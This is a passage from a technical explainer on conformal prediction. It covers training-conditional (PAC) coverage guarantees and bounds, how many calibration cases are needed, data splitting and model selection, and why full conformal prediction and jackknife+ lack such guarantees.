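Split conformal prediction therefore satisfies the PAC guarantee exactly when P(B ≤ n−k) ≤ δ, which is Vovk's Proposition 2b. This probability equals the Beta law's probability that coverage is below 1−α. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), on predicting which states a physical system can reach, inverts the Beta form to find how many calibration cases a given δ requires.

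If scores can tie, there may be no score with exactly a share α of cases above it. Vovk then picks r so that at most a share α of cases score above r and at least a share α score at or above it. As before, the threshold is too low only if at most n−k calibration scores are at or above r, but each score now has a probability of at least α of being there. A higher probability makes a low count less likely, so the binomial sum becomes an upper bound on the chance that the threshold is too low, and the guarantee still holds.

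Like the Beta law, the proof needs independent draws, and it holds for any model that someone fitted beforehand on separate data.

Vovk's Proposition 2a trades some precision for a formula that fits on one line. Suppose the user runs the ordinary procedure at a stricter *working level* α′ < α, so that k = ⌈(1−α′)(n+1)⌉. Then n−k is at most α′n. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average of independent quantities strays far from its expected value, gives

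P(B ≤ α′n) ≤ exp(−2n(α−α′)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for α shows that, with probability at least 1−δ over the calibration data,

miss rate ≤ α′ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The second term does not depend on the data, so the user can subtract it from the target level in advance and run the method at the reduced level. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes this as the standard way to keep the miss rate within the target for a share 1−δ of calibration samples.

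### Which calibration score becomes the threshold

With n = 1,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Hoeffding allowance is √(ln 20/2,000) = 0.0387, so the working level is 0.0613 and the threshold is the 940th smallest calibration score. The usual marginal method uses the 901st.

The exact condition uses the largest whole number j for which a binomial variable with 1,000 trials and success probability 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of being j or less. In Hulsman's tables, j is 84. The threshold is therefore the 916th smallest score, with 84 scores above it, and the working level is 85/1,001, or 0.0849.

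| Way of setting the threshold | Working level α′ | Threshold, counted from the smallest score | Calibration scores above it | Chance that the miss rate exceeds 10% | Marginal miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual marginal recipe | 0.100 | 901st | 99 | 48% | 9.99% |
| Exact binomial condition | 0.085 | 916th | 84 | 4.9% | 8.5% |
| Duchi's variance-based bound | 0.075 | 925th | 75 | 0.4% | 7.6% |
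| Hoeffding bound | 0.061 | 940th | 60 | 0.0004% | 6.1% |

The user accepted a 5% chance of a bad draw, but the Hoeffding threshold reduces that chance to about four in a million and makes the intervals wider for every patient. The threshold is this strict because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any success probability, including one half, where the count varies most. At a success probability of 0.1, the variance is 0.09 per case instead of 0.25. Computing the exact condition takes a fraction of a second, so the Hoeffding formula is better for rough planning than for setting a threshold that will be in use for years.

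For the same n and α, reducing δ, the risk of a bad draw, from 10% to 0.1% moves the threshold by only 16 places. In Hulsman's tables, the threshold is the 913th score for δ = 10%, the 922nd for δ = 1% and the 929th for δ = 0.1%.

The tables can also be read in the other direction, to find the PAC guarantee for a threshold already calibrated in the usual way. With 1,000 calibration cases, the ordinary 10% threshold has a guaranteed miss rate of at most 11.59% at δ = 5%, 12.31% at δ = 1% and 13.14% at δ = 0.1%. The user reports one of these rates instead of 10% and doesn't need to change the software.

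Vovk's spam experiment allows a rough check of the binomial and Hoeffding bounds. With his 999 calibration emails and a level of 5%, the binomial condition limits the miss rate to about 6.2% in 95% of draws of the calibration set, and the Hoeffding bound limits it to 8.9%. Two of the eight observed error rates, 6.9% and 7.7%, were above 6.2%. Because the observed rates also include test noise, about one in nine should exceed 6.2%, so two in eight is not surprising.

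### Sharper bounds and what else they give

John Duchi, a statistician at Stanford University, returned to Vovk's result in 2025. The preprint of his paper, *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025), first gives a short proof of the Hoeffding form, close to the one above. It then replaces Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, which takes the variance into account. The miss rate of a threshold at level α′ is then, with probability at least 1−δ, at most α′ + γ, where

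γ = 4L/(3n) + √( (4L/(3n))² + 2α′(1−α′)L/n ) and L = ln(1/δ).

For large n the term with α′(1−α′) dominates, so the allowance shrinks as the target becomes stricter, whereas the Hoeffding allowance is the same for a 1% target as for a 50% one. Vovk had already described a variant with a similar advantage for small α. In the example, that variant gives a working level of 0.073, slightly stricter than Duchi's 0.075.

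When α is small, Duchi's bound has a sharper leading term than Hoeffding's, but the full bound can be looser at small n. At α′ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's allowance is smaller until the calibration set reaches about 104 cases. Duchi's description of his bound as always sharper for small α is therefore true of the leading term but not of the full formula.

Cherian's point that coverage cannot approach its target faster than 1/√n applies here too. Duchi makes the dependence on α explicit by citing a lower bound by Areces and colleagues. For any method that sets a limit on the scores, there is some distribution under which coverage is off by at least a constant times √(α(1−α)/n), with a probability that does not shrink as n grows. Better theory can therefore improve only the constants.

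A second proof in the same paper works with all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the largest gap, over every possible threshold, between the share of calibration scores above it and the share in the population. This yields a limit on both sides. If scores are distinct, then with probability at least 1−2exp(−2nγ²),

1−α−γ ≤ C(D) ≤ 1−α + 1/n + γ.

With 1,000 calibration cases, the general inequality puts coverage between 85.7% and 94.4% with 95% probability. The Beta law narrows this range to about 88.1% to 91.8%, so the general inequality is conservative here too. The upper limit is useful because a predictor that covers far more than 90% of cases has needlessly wide intervals. *Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) uses the same inequality for a method that gives calibration cases unequal weights. In that method, the rank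 of the new score no longer directly determines coverage, so a different proof is needed.

Duchi's main use for the technique is a threshold that differs between groups of cases, such as hospital wards. He fits the group thresholds on the calibration data and shows that, with high probability over those data, the miss rate in every group at once exceeds α by at most a term of order

√( α d log n / (n P(G)) ),

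plus a smaller one, where d is the number of groups and P(G) is the share of cases in group G. The product n P(G) is the number of calibration cases that one expects from the group, so small wards get a weak guarantee. The bound contains an unspecified constant, which means that it shows how the error scales but does not give a hospital a number to use. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) also uses PAC-style limits to approach coverage for particular inputs.

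### How the two guarantees relate

A PAC guarantee always implies a marginal one. With probability at least 1−δ the miss rate is at most α, and in the remaining draws it is at most 1. Averaging over draws gives

marginal miss rate ≤ (1−δ)α + δ = α + δ − αδ,

which is at most α + δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 the limit is 14.5%. This holds for any method, including one that fails completely after an unlucky draw. Split conformal prediction does much better, because its unlucky thresholds are only slightly too low. Hulsman works out its marginal miss rate under the exact condition. In the example it is 8.5%, so the PAC threshold meets the ordinary 10% marginal guarantee with room to spare.

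A marginal guarantee at level α puts no useful limit on the chance that the predictor obtained from one calibration draw has a long-run error rate above α. Suppose a method's error rate is 10.1% after 99 calibration draws in 100 and zero after the other one. Its marginal error rate is 9.999%, within the 10% limit, yet 99% of draws produce a predictor with an error rate above 10%.

Marginal coverage can still give a PAC statement if the method is run at a far stricter level. By Markov's inequality, any method with a marginal miss rate of at most αδ has a miss rate above α in at most a fraction δ of draws. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means running the method at 0.5%. With 1,000 calibration cases, the threshold would be the 996th smallest score, compared with the 916th from the binomial argument. The binomial argument gives a lower threshold because it uses how split conformal prediction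 chooses its threshold, while the Markov argument uses only marginal coverage.

### Tolerance regions

Classical tolerance regions already provided this guarantee. In 1941 Wilks built them as intervals from the r-th to the s-th smallest of n sampled values. Their coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters s−r and n−s+r+1 for any continuous population distribution.

Suppose a factory measures 46 randomly chosen bolts. The coverage of the interval from the shortest to the longest follows a Beta(45, 2) distribution, and the probability that it is below 90% is 4.8%. The factory can therefore state with 95% confidence that at least 90% of all its bolts have lengths in that range. This is a PAC guarantee with α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

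Abraham Wald extended the method to measurements with several dimensions in 1943, and John Tukey extended it to regions of general shape in 1947. In the years between, Henry Scheffé and Tukey showed that Wilks's intervals also work for populations with ties.

Wilks's intervals predict a number using only earlier numbers of the same kind. Split conformal prediction can use other information about the new case because it reduces each case to a single score. For example, a patient's record may have hundreds of entries, but the trained model and the known length of stay reduce it to one number, the error. Vovk's appendix shows that the split method is Wilks's interval applied to these scores. The interval runs from minus infinity to the k-th smallest score, and the last step converts it into a set of answers. Because the model is trained on separate data, the scores are an ordinary sample from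 one population, and the 1940s theory applies without change.

Vovk and Hulsman both mention that Tukey's regions are also a special case of full conformal prediction. In 2012, Vovk left open whether the PAC guarantee extends to the full method beyond these classical cases, and suspected that no universal result exists.

### Hold-out tests and binomial confidence intervals

Machine learning has a second ancestor of the same result, in the ordinary practice of testing a model on held-out cases. If a fixed prediction rule makes j errors on n held-out cases, an upper limit on its error rate is the value p that satisfies

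P(a binomial variable with n trials and success probability p is at most j) = δ.

The true error rate exceeds this limit with probability at most δ. The limit is the one-sided form of the confidence interval for a proportion that Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. Vovk finds his Proposition 2b very similar to a hold-out bound of this type from a 2005 tutorial by John Langford.

A rule that makes 84 errors on 1,000 held-out cases has an upper limit on its error rate of just under 10% at δ = 0.05. The conformal calculation also gives 84 because both procedures solve the same equation, the hold-out test for the error limit and split conformal prediction for the number of errors. In a hold-out test the rule is fixed and the number of errors depends on the sample, whereas split conformal prediction fixes the number of calibration errors at 84 and adjusts the threshold until exactly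 that many scores lie above it.

Hulsman makes the connection precise through upper confidence bound calibration. This procedure uses the calibration data to compute an upper limit on the miss rate for every possible threshold. It then picks the smallest threshold such that the limit is at most α there and at every larger threshold. With the binomial limit, this picks the same calibration score as the exact PAC condition. The procedure also works for other measures of error that shrink as prediction sets grow, such as the share of a tumour's pixels that a segmentation model leaves out.

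Coppola and Mazo (2025) argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that the resemblance has led engineers into errors when testing the safety of control systems. In these tests, an engineer simulates a robot from n random starting states to find an upper limit on b, the probability that a run ends in an unsafe state. Three papers from 2024 derived such limits from Vovk's theorem, but Coppola and Mazo argue that the theorem does not support them.

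The counterexample has two calibration runs. The score is 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, and the threshold is the smaller of the two scores. If both runs are unsafe, the threshold is 1 and the prediction set contains both outcomes. Otherwise the threshold is 0 and the set contains only "safe". The binomial condition gives a PAC guarantee with 1−δ = α². For α = 0.9, at least 81% of calibration draws give a set with at least 10% coverage.

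Now suppose that b is 0.95. The set "safe" covers only 5% of runs, so it fails the target. Two unsafe runs occur in 0.95² = 90.25% of draws, and the set then covers every possible run. The guarantee therefore holds, but only because of these uninformative sets. In the other 9.75% of draws, the engineer sees the set "safe" and may conclude with 81% confidence that b is at most 0.9, which is wrong every time because b is 0.95. Coppola and Mazo infer that the PAC guarantee describes how often the procedure produces a predictor with enough coverage and does not estimate the probability of a fixed event such as an unsafe run.

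They are right about the interpretation, but wrong to say that the conformal construction cannot produce a confidence limit. Suppose the engineer claims "b is at most α" only when the set excludes the unsafe outcome, and claims nothing otherwise. If b is above α, the engineer makes this false claim with probability 1−b², which is less than 1−α² = δ. In the example, that happens in 9.75% of draws, within the permitted 19%. The claim is therefore a valid but crude confidence limit, and letting the limit vary with the number of unsafe runs turns it into the Clopper–Pearson limit. They are still right that an engineer who wants to know b should compute a binomial interval directly.

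Coppola and Mazo also point out that anyone using the theorem must fix both the working level and the target miss rate before looking at the calibration scores, and they fault one of the 2024 papers for choosing them afterwards. Choosing afterwards requires a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, such as the one in Duchi's second proof.

### What δ means for the user

δ is the probability that calibration produces a predictor whose long-run miss rate is above the chosen limit. The most common misreading treats δ as an extra chance of error on each prediction. With δ at 5%, a limit of 10%, and the 916th score as the threshold, if 1,000 hospitals each calibrated on 1,000 of their own patients, about 49 would get a predictor with a long-run miss rate above 10%. At the other 951 or so, δ adds no chance of error for any later patient.

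When δ = 5%, the chance of a very high miss rate is far below 5% with the split method. The binomial formula gives the chance of exceeding any miss rate. For the same threshold, the chance that the miss rate exceeds 12% is about 0.015%, so this would happen at fewer than one of the 1,000 hospitals on average. This result is specific to the split method, since the PAC guarantee alone would allow a predictor to miss every case after an unlucky draw.

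A hospital cannot tell from its calibration scores whether it is one of the 49. An unlucky calibration set has too few badly predicted patients, so its scores look like those from a slightly better model. The 95% therefore describes the calibration procedure, while the miss rate of any one margin either is or is not below 10%. Only the true outcomes of later patients could provide evidence about a particular margin's miss rate. A hospital that collects them can apply the binomial limit to its margin, as it would to any other fixed rule.

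## How many calibration points are needed, and what may they be used for?

Very few calibration cases are enough for a finite threshold with marginal coverage. The usual rank, ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉, is at most n only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which is 9 for 90% coverage.

The PAC guarantee requires more calibration points. The most cautious finite threshold is the largest calibration score, and by the Beta law its coverage falls below 1−α with probability (1−α)ⁿ. A finite threshold can therefore meet the guarantee only if (1−α)ⁿ is at most δ. For α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes at least 29 points, because 0.9²⁸ is 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%.

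| Target coverage | Least n, marginal guarantee | Least n, PAC with 95% confidence | Least n, PAC with 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 99 | 299 | 459 |

Someone who cannot collect more cases can instead solve the condition for the miss rate. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) gives the lowest miss rate that n cases can support as 1 − δ^(1/n). For the hospital with nine calibration patients and δ = 0.05, this is 28%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that its margin of 3.6 days covers at least 72% of stays.

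At these minimum sizes the sets are wide. With 29 cases, the largest score covers 96.7% of new cases on average, although the user asked for only 90%. A single badly predicted patient among the 29 also sets the margin for all later patients. The Hoeffding formula gives no finite threshold at the same α and δ with fewer than 170 cases, so the exact binomial condition is the better choice for a small calibration set.

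### What a larger calibration set buys

The table applies the binomial condition for 90% coverage with 95% confidence. The last column assumes normally distributed errors and compares the interval that covers a share 1−α′ of them with the interval that covers exactly 90%.

| Calibration cases n | Threshold, counted from the smallest score | Working level α′ | Extra width for normal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
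| 50 | 49th | 3.9% | 25% |
| 100 | 96th | 5.0% | 19% |
| 200 | 188th | 6.5% | 12% |
| 500 | 462nd | 7.8% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 916th | 8.5% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 1,823rd | 8.9% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 4,536th | 9.3% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 9,050th | 9.5% | 1.5% |

For large n, the working level is close to α − 1.64√(α(1−α)/n). Going from 50 calibration cases to 1,000 removes most of the extra width, and adding another 9,000 removes only 3 or 4 percentage points more. When errors have heavier tails than the normal distribution, lowering the working level widens the intervals more, because the largest scores lie further apart.

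Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes, because coverage then usually lies between 88% and 92%. That advice suits a 90% target, but αn, the number of calibration cases expected to exceed the ideal threshold, matters more than n. With 1,000 cases and a 99% target, αn is only 10 and the working level is 0.5%, half the permitted miss rate. The ratio is the same with 100 cases and a 90% target.

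### Training data or calibration data

The model cannot learn from the labelled cases in the calibration set. More training data reduces the model's errors, and more calibration data makes the threshold less cautious. Practitioners often split the data in half by habit.

Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, worked out which split gives the narrowest intervals on average under the marginal guarantee. If the error distribution is symmetric, the expected width exceeds the ideal width by two terms. One falls as 1/n, where n is the number of calibration cases. The other falls as t^(−β), where t is the number of training cases and β is larger for models that learn faster. The best split makes the two terms about equal.

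In linear regression β is 1, so the training and calibration sets should be of similar size. Kernel regression averages the outcomes of nearby cases and learns slowly when there are many inputs. With d inputs, the training set size t should grow as n^(1+d/4), where n is the calibration set size. For five inputs, this is n^2.25. Neural networks also need most of the data for training.

These rules give only the rate of growth, so a user still has to find the constant. Das and colleagues do this by trying several splits on small subsets of the data and extrapolating the best one to the full size. On a data set of concrete strengths with 824 cases for training and calibration, a neural network gave the narrowest intervals on subsets of 206 when 66% of the cases went to training. Extrapolating to all 824 cases gave a training share of 88%, consistent with their results from trying the splits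 on the full set. In simulations with 2,000 cases and five inputs, the same procedure gave training shares of 91% for kernel regression and 93% for neural networks.

Training on 88% of the data leaves 99 concrete samples for calibration. Average width is then near its minimum, but coverage for a single calibration draw has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The PAC guarantee changes the best split, because the extra width it requires falls only as 1/√n in the calibration size n. Setting that extra width equal to the training term makes the training size t grow as n^(1/2+d/8), or n^1.125 for five inputs. Das and colleagues get the same rate when they consider the variability of the width as well as its average. A fixed predictor with a PAC guarantee should therefore get a larger share for calibration than in their headline figures.

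### Separate guarantees for separate groups

A hospital that wants 90% coverage in each of ten wards has to compute ten thresholds, each from that ward's own patients. Each ward needs at least 9 cases for the marginal guarantee, or 29 for the PAC guarantee at 95% confidence, so the hospital needs about ten times as many cases as it would for a single threshold. A simple way to make the 95% confidence hold for all ten wards at once is to allow each ward a 0.5% chance of falling below 90% coverage, which raises the minimum to 51 cases per ward.

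The hospital needs more admissions if its wards differ in size. A ward that receives 5% of admissions supplies 29 patients only after about 580 hospital admissions on average. Calibrating each ward separately also lowers the working level. With a thousand calibration patients, the hospital can use a level of 8.5% if it pools them, but only 5.0% if it divides them evenly among ten wards.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, describe the same problem in aircraft design. Engineers train a fast model to approximate a slow simulation and want to know its error in each region of the aircraft. Some regions may contain very few simulated points even if the whole data set is large.

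### What the calibration cases must not touch

Both guarantees assume that calibration cases and new cases get their scores in the same way. A calibration case that was also used to train the model violates this assumption, because its score is too small.

The same problem arises, less obviously, when a developer uses the calibration set to decide when to stop training, to tune the penalty in ridge regression, or to choose among several scores. The safe order is to choose the model, the score, α and δ using other data, and only then compute the calibration scores.

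The calibration set cannot be used to check the finished predictor either. If the threshold is the 916th of 1,000 scores, the prediction sets cover 916 of the 1,000 calibration cases whatever the model, so that figure does not measure coverage on new cases. Zwart therefore keeps a separate audit set and uses it to compute Clopper–Pearson limits for the rates that matter to the user, such as how often a single-label prediction is wrong.

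### Picking the narrowest of several candidates

Suppose the hospital has several models for length of stay, calibrates each on the same nine patients, and keeps the one with the smallest margin. To isolate the effect of this selection, assume the models are equally good and their errors are independent.

1. The margin for each model is its largest error on the nine patients. Its coverage is at most t with probability t⁹, as in the original example.
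2. All the models have the same error distribution, so the smallest margin is also the one with the lowest coverage.
3. With K models, the lowest coverage exceeds t with probability (1−t⁹)^K. Adding this up over all t from 0 to 1 gives the average coverage of the chosen model, which is the product of 9i/(9i+1) for i from 1 to K.

Average coverage is 90% with one model, 85.3% with two, 82.2% with three, 78.3% with five and 72.9% with ten. Each model alone still has a valid 90% marginal guarantee. The hospital loses coverage because it selects the model whose calibration errors happened to be small.

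Larger calibration sets reduce the loss of coverage. With ten such models, average coverage after selection is about 85% for 100 calibration cases and 88.5% for 1,000. The loss is also smaller when models make their large errors on the same patients, as real models tend to do. If one model is clearly better than the rest, the hospital will pick it for that reason and lose little coverage.

*Selection and Aggregation of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2021) compares two procedures for this situation. The first returns the narrowest of the K sets, and its validity does not readily follow. The second picks a candidate on the calibration data, then recomputes the threshold on a third part of the data. This restores the ordinary guarantee because the choice is made before the scores from the third part are used.

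The alternative is a bound that holds for all K candidates at once. If the user calibrates each candidate with risk δ/K instead of δ, the chance that any of them falls short of the target coverage is at most δ, so the user may choose among them in any way, including by width.

With 1,000 cases, ten candidates and δ = 0.05, the joint bound sets each candidate's threshold at its 925th smallest score, a working level of 7.6%. Using 500 of the cases for selection and the other 500 for the final threshold gives 7.8%, so the two remedies perform about equally well here. With two or three candidates, the joint bound allows a higher working level than the second hold-out. With a hundred, the joint bound's working level drops to 7.0%, so the second hold-out is better.

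Other methods try to avoid both drawbacks. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) uses stable selection rules, whose outcomes depend only weakly on the data, and adjusts the coverage accordingly. *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection* (2024) uses the new case together with the calibration cases to choose the model, an approach similar to full conformal prediction.

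The harm from reusing calibration data is not always visible. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) addresses reusing one calibration set across successive stages of selection. An artificial example built to expose the problem had 40 calibration cases and two stages, with a combined target of 25%. Using fresh cases at each stage gave 27.3%, and reuse gave 24.4%. This shortfall is small, but it means the guarantee no longer holds, and on easier data a test might not detect the shortfall.

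### Corrections for small calibration sets

Two recent proposals offer a small-sample guarantee under new names. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues let the user choose a minimum coverage and a confidence level, then use the Beta distribution of coverage to find the lowest rank that achieves both. Their search equation sets the probability of falling below that minimum equal to the confidence level, but it should be one minus the confidence level, as in their appendix. Their motivation is that with 100 calibration cases and a 90% target, about one in ten standard conformal predictors covers less than 86% of future cases. They also show how to report a minimum coverage for a predictor already in use.

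Zwart's Small-Sample Beta Correction uses the same Beta law to set the rank. Both methods agree with the exact binomial condition, so they give the same threshold for a long-run miss rate. Because the Beta law is exact when scores never tie, no lower calibration score could meet the PAC condition.

Zwart's simulations show how much more conservative a looser bound is when data are scarce. The target was 90% coverage over a batch of 100 new cases, with a 10% risk of falling short. With 100 calibration cases, the Beta correction set the nominal miss rate at 5.9%, and the batch fell short in 9.6% of draws, compared with 41% without a correction. A correction based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality set the rate at 1.0%, although its formula gave a negative rate for calibration sets of fewer than 150 cases.

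Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, start from a different question. They want a probability statement about the predictor given the calibration data in hand, and they allow losses other than a plain miss, such as the share of objects in a photograph that the prediction set leaves out. Their method has these steps:

1. Sort the n calibration losses. They divide the population into n+1 slices, whose sizes are unknown.
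2. For independent draws from a continuous distribution, the slice sizes follow a flat Dirichlet distribution, in which every way of dividing 1 into n+1 parts is equally likely.
3. Assume the worst within each slice, so that every case in it has the loss at the slice's upper end. The top slice gets the largest possible loss.
4. The total, weighted by slice size, is a random upper bound on the average loss. Choose the smallest prediction sets for which this bound is below α with probability 1−δ.

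For ordinary coverage, the bound is the combined size of the slices above the threshold, which follows a Beta distribution. Requiring its average to be at most α gives the usual split conformal threshold, as Snell and Griffiths point out. Requiring it to be at most α with probability 1−δ gives the binomial threshold again. The Bayesian approach therefore gives no new threshold for coverage, and its benefit is for graded losses.

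The benefit is real on MS-COCO, a collection of photographs with several labelled objects each. The experiment used 1,000 calibration images, limited the share of missed objects and allowed a 5% risk of exceeding the limit. Over 10,000 random splits, a method with only a marginal guarantee exceeded the limit in 43.8% of trials and averaged 2.93 labels per set. A Hoeffding-based PAC method never exceeded it but averaged 3.57 labels. The Bayesian method exceeded it in 5.1% of trials and averaged 3.04 labels.

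With very little data, the worst-case assumption in step 3 makes the Bayesian method overly conservative. In a simulation with ten calibration cases and a limit of 0.4, the method exceeded the limit in 0.11% of trials, far below the permitted 5%, and its average loss was 0.18.

The Dirichlet distribution describes the slices before anyone sees the losses. It still describes them afterwards only for someone who learns nothing from the observed values about their positions in the population, so Snell and Griffiths overstate the result when they present it as valid for any prior belief about the losses. A planner who knows from experience that errors of ten days are common would realise that a largest error of 3.6 days was lucky, and would expect less coverage than the formula gives. The method also needs an upper limit on the loss and, as *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses,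 new data from the same distribution as the calibration data.

### Does every prediction need a fresh calibration set?

The marginal guarantee holds for each later case individually, even when the same calibration set is reused. Reuse matters only for one user's long-run miss rate, which may not converge to α. Balinsky and Balinsky (2025) write in *When Can We Reuse a Calibration Set for Multiple Conformal Predictions?* that the standard guarantee typically requires a new calibration set for each prediction, and that repeated use of one set can compromise it. Read literally, this is wrong.

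Their actual aim is a guarantee that holds for the calibration set in hand, which is a sensible one. They build it from Markov's inequality, the basic tool of a family of methods that use e-values (non-negative statistics with a known limit on their average). If a score S is never negative and has mean μ, then S reaches μ/α or more with probability at most α. The mean μ is unknown, but for scores between 0 and 1 Hoeffding's inequality says that it is at most the calibration average plus t, with probability at least 1 − exp(−2nt²). The threshold is therefore

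(calibration average + t) / α.

They tried it on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a network that classified 86% of the test images correctly. The score was one minus the network's probability for the true class, and it averaged 0.158 over 5,000 calibration images. Adding t = 0.02 to this average, for a confidence of 98%, and dividing by α = 0.2 gave a threshold of 0.178/0.2 = 0.89. Of 5,000 further images, 4,150 got a single label, 663 got two and 187 got three or more.

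The 80% coverage target is easy to meet here because the network's single best guess is right more than 80% of the time. No image got an empty set, so every set contained the best guess, and coverage must have been at least about 86%. With the same α and confidence, the binomial condition sets the threshold at the 4,060th smallest of the 5,000 scores. This threshold includes 81% of the calibration cases, so it must be below 0.89.

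At a stricter target of 90% coverage, this construction would set the threshold at 1.78. No score can exceed 1, so every image would get all ten labels. With this network, the construction cannot give informative sets for any target above about 82%, however many new images there are. The binomial condition has no such limit, and it also works for scores without an upper bound, such as errors measured in days.

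The e-value construction has one advantage over the binomial condition. Its limit on μ does not involve α, so the guarantee holds for every α at once and the user may choose the target coverage after seeing the calibration scores. But the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality allows the same choice with far fewer calibration cases. With 5,000 cases and the same 98% confidence, its allowance is also 0.02, so the user can take the threshold that leaves 18% of the calibration scores above it for 80% coverage, or the one that leaves 8% above it for 90% coverage.

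## Why does full conformal prediction not carry the same guarantee?

The PAC guarantees described so far apply to the split method, which must hold some labelled cases out of training. A hospital with only 200 records would rather use full conformal prediction, which trains on all of them, and would also like to know how often its intervals will contain the true value over the coming year.

The full method also has that long-run rate, although the hospital keeps no single fitted model. It keeps its n records and the fitting algorithm, which together determine the prediction set for any new patient. With the records D held fixed, the method therefore has a data-conditional coverage C(D), which averages at least 1−α over draws of D. Vovk suspected in 2012 that no stronger result holds for every algorithm, and Michael Bian and Rina Foygel Barber proved it a decade later.

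### Where the proof for the split method breaks

The PAC proof for the split method treats the calibration scores as independent trials. This is valid because the model is trained on other data, so replacing one calibration patient changes only that patient's score.

In the full method, every score comes from a model fitted to all n+1 cases, including the case being scored. When the model is the average and the candidate for the new patient is 5 days, the four patients who stayed 1, 2, 3 and 4 days give an average of 3, so the 1-day patient has a score of 2. If a patient who stayed 14 days replaces the 4-day patient, the average rises to 5 and the 1-day patient's score rises to 4, even though that patient's own stay is the same.

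The scores are therefore exchangeable but not independent given a fixed model, so the binomial count no longer applies. The rank argument still holds, but only on average over draws of the labelled data. For some draws, almost every future patient's score could rank near the top.

### Bian and Barber's clock

Bian and Barber built an algorithm that behaves this way, in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*. A small version shows how it works. Sort patients by some continuous measurement, such as blood pressure, into ten equally common groups numbered 0 to 9. Assume that almost nobody stays in hospital for 30 days or more, and let α = 0.1. To predict a patient's stay, the algorithm does the following:

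1. Add up the group numbers of all patients in the data set.
2. Subtract the patient's own group number.
3. If the result ends in 0, predict 60 days. Otherwise predict 0 days.

The last digit of the sum of the patients' group numbers does not depend on the order of the patients, so the algorithm meets the requirement of full conformal prediction.

Suppose the group numbers of 1,000 labelled patients add up to 4,510. A new patient from group 7 brings the total to 4,517. To predict that patient's stay, the algorithm subtracts 7 and gets 4,510 again, so it predicts 60 days. It would also predict 60 days for a patient from any other group, because it always subtracts the new patient's own group number.

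For a labelled patient in group 3, the algorithm computes 4,517 − 3 = 4,514 and predicts 0 days, so the score is the patient's actual stay, which is under 30 days. Among labelled patients, only those in group 7 get the same 60-day prediction as the new patient. If they make up slightly less than a tenth of the records, the threshold stays below 30 days. The new patient's set then includes only stays within 30 days of 60. It contains no stay shorter than 30 days, so it misses the actual stay of almost every patient.

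If the labelled total ends in any other digit, every new patient gets a prediction of 0 days, and the threshold is high enough to cover nearly all of them. The intervals would therefore be almost always wrong at one hospital in ten and almost always right at the other nine. The earlier example of the ten-sided die had the same split, but here the labelled data determine the outcome.

With only ten groups, the trick fails whenever a tenth or more of the labelled patients share the new patient's group, which happens about half the time. Bian and Barber avoid this by dividing the clock into a very large number of positions and making the bad zone slightly narrower than a share α of the circle. With high probability, enough labelled cases then fall outside the zone whatever the new case's position. They conclude that, for any distribution with continuous inputs and any n of at least 2, there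 is an algorithm for which

P( miss rate ≥ 1 − 1/n² ) ≥ α − 6√(ln n / n).

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches α. Because the marginal miss rate is at most α, the remaining data sets must then have almost complete coverage. More labelled data therefore does not solve the problem, although it does for the split method.

At α = 0.1 the bound is negative, and therefore uninformative, until n reaches about 38,000. This threshold is high largely because of the constant 6, which Bian and Barber chose to keep the formula short. An earlier line of their proof gives the bound α − √(2 ln n / n) − 5/n when the clock is fine enough. This is positive from about n = 1,600, and at n = 10,000 it shows that at least 5.6% of data sets lead to almost total failure.

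Nobody would use this algorithm, because building it requires knowing the range of the answers and the distribution of the inputs, which is needed to divide them into equal groups. Its predictions also ignore any information in the labelled patients' stays. The theorem shows that full conformal prediction has no guarantee covering every algorithm, as the split method does, but it does not show that sensible algorithms fail.

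The split method would remain safe even with this algorithm. It trains once, so the total is fixed, and the resulting model predicts 60 days for one group of patients and 0 days for the other nine groups. The model predicts terribly, but its calibration scores are independent, and its coverage follows the Beta law, as any other model's would.

### Methods between split and full

Two other methods avoid setting data aside and need far fewer fits than the full method. *Jackknife+* fits n models, each without one of the labelled cases. It then lowers and raises each model's prediction for the new case by that model's absolute error on the case it left out. The interval runs from the m-th largest lowered prediction to the m-th smallest raised one, where m = ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉. *CV+* does the same with K models, each fitted without one of K equal groups of labelled cases.

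For the four patients with stays of 1 to 4 days and α = 0.2, the leave-one-out averages are 3, 2.67, 2.33 and 2, with errors of 2, 0.67, 0.67 and 2. Adding each error to its average gives a maximum of 5, and subtracting each error gives a minimum of 0. Jackknife+ therefore gives an interval from 0 to 5 days, the same as full conformal prediction, after four fits.

Without further assumptions, jackknife+ guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1−2α, though in practice coverage is usually close to 1−α. Bian and Barber show that jackknife+ has the same data-conditional problem as full conformal prediction. In a variant of the clock example, the algorithm predicts every left-out labelled case well and every new case badly.

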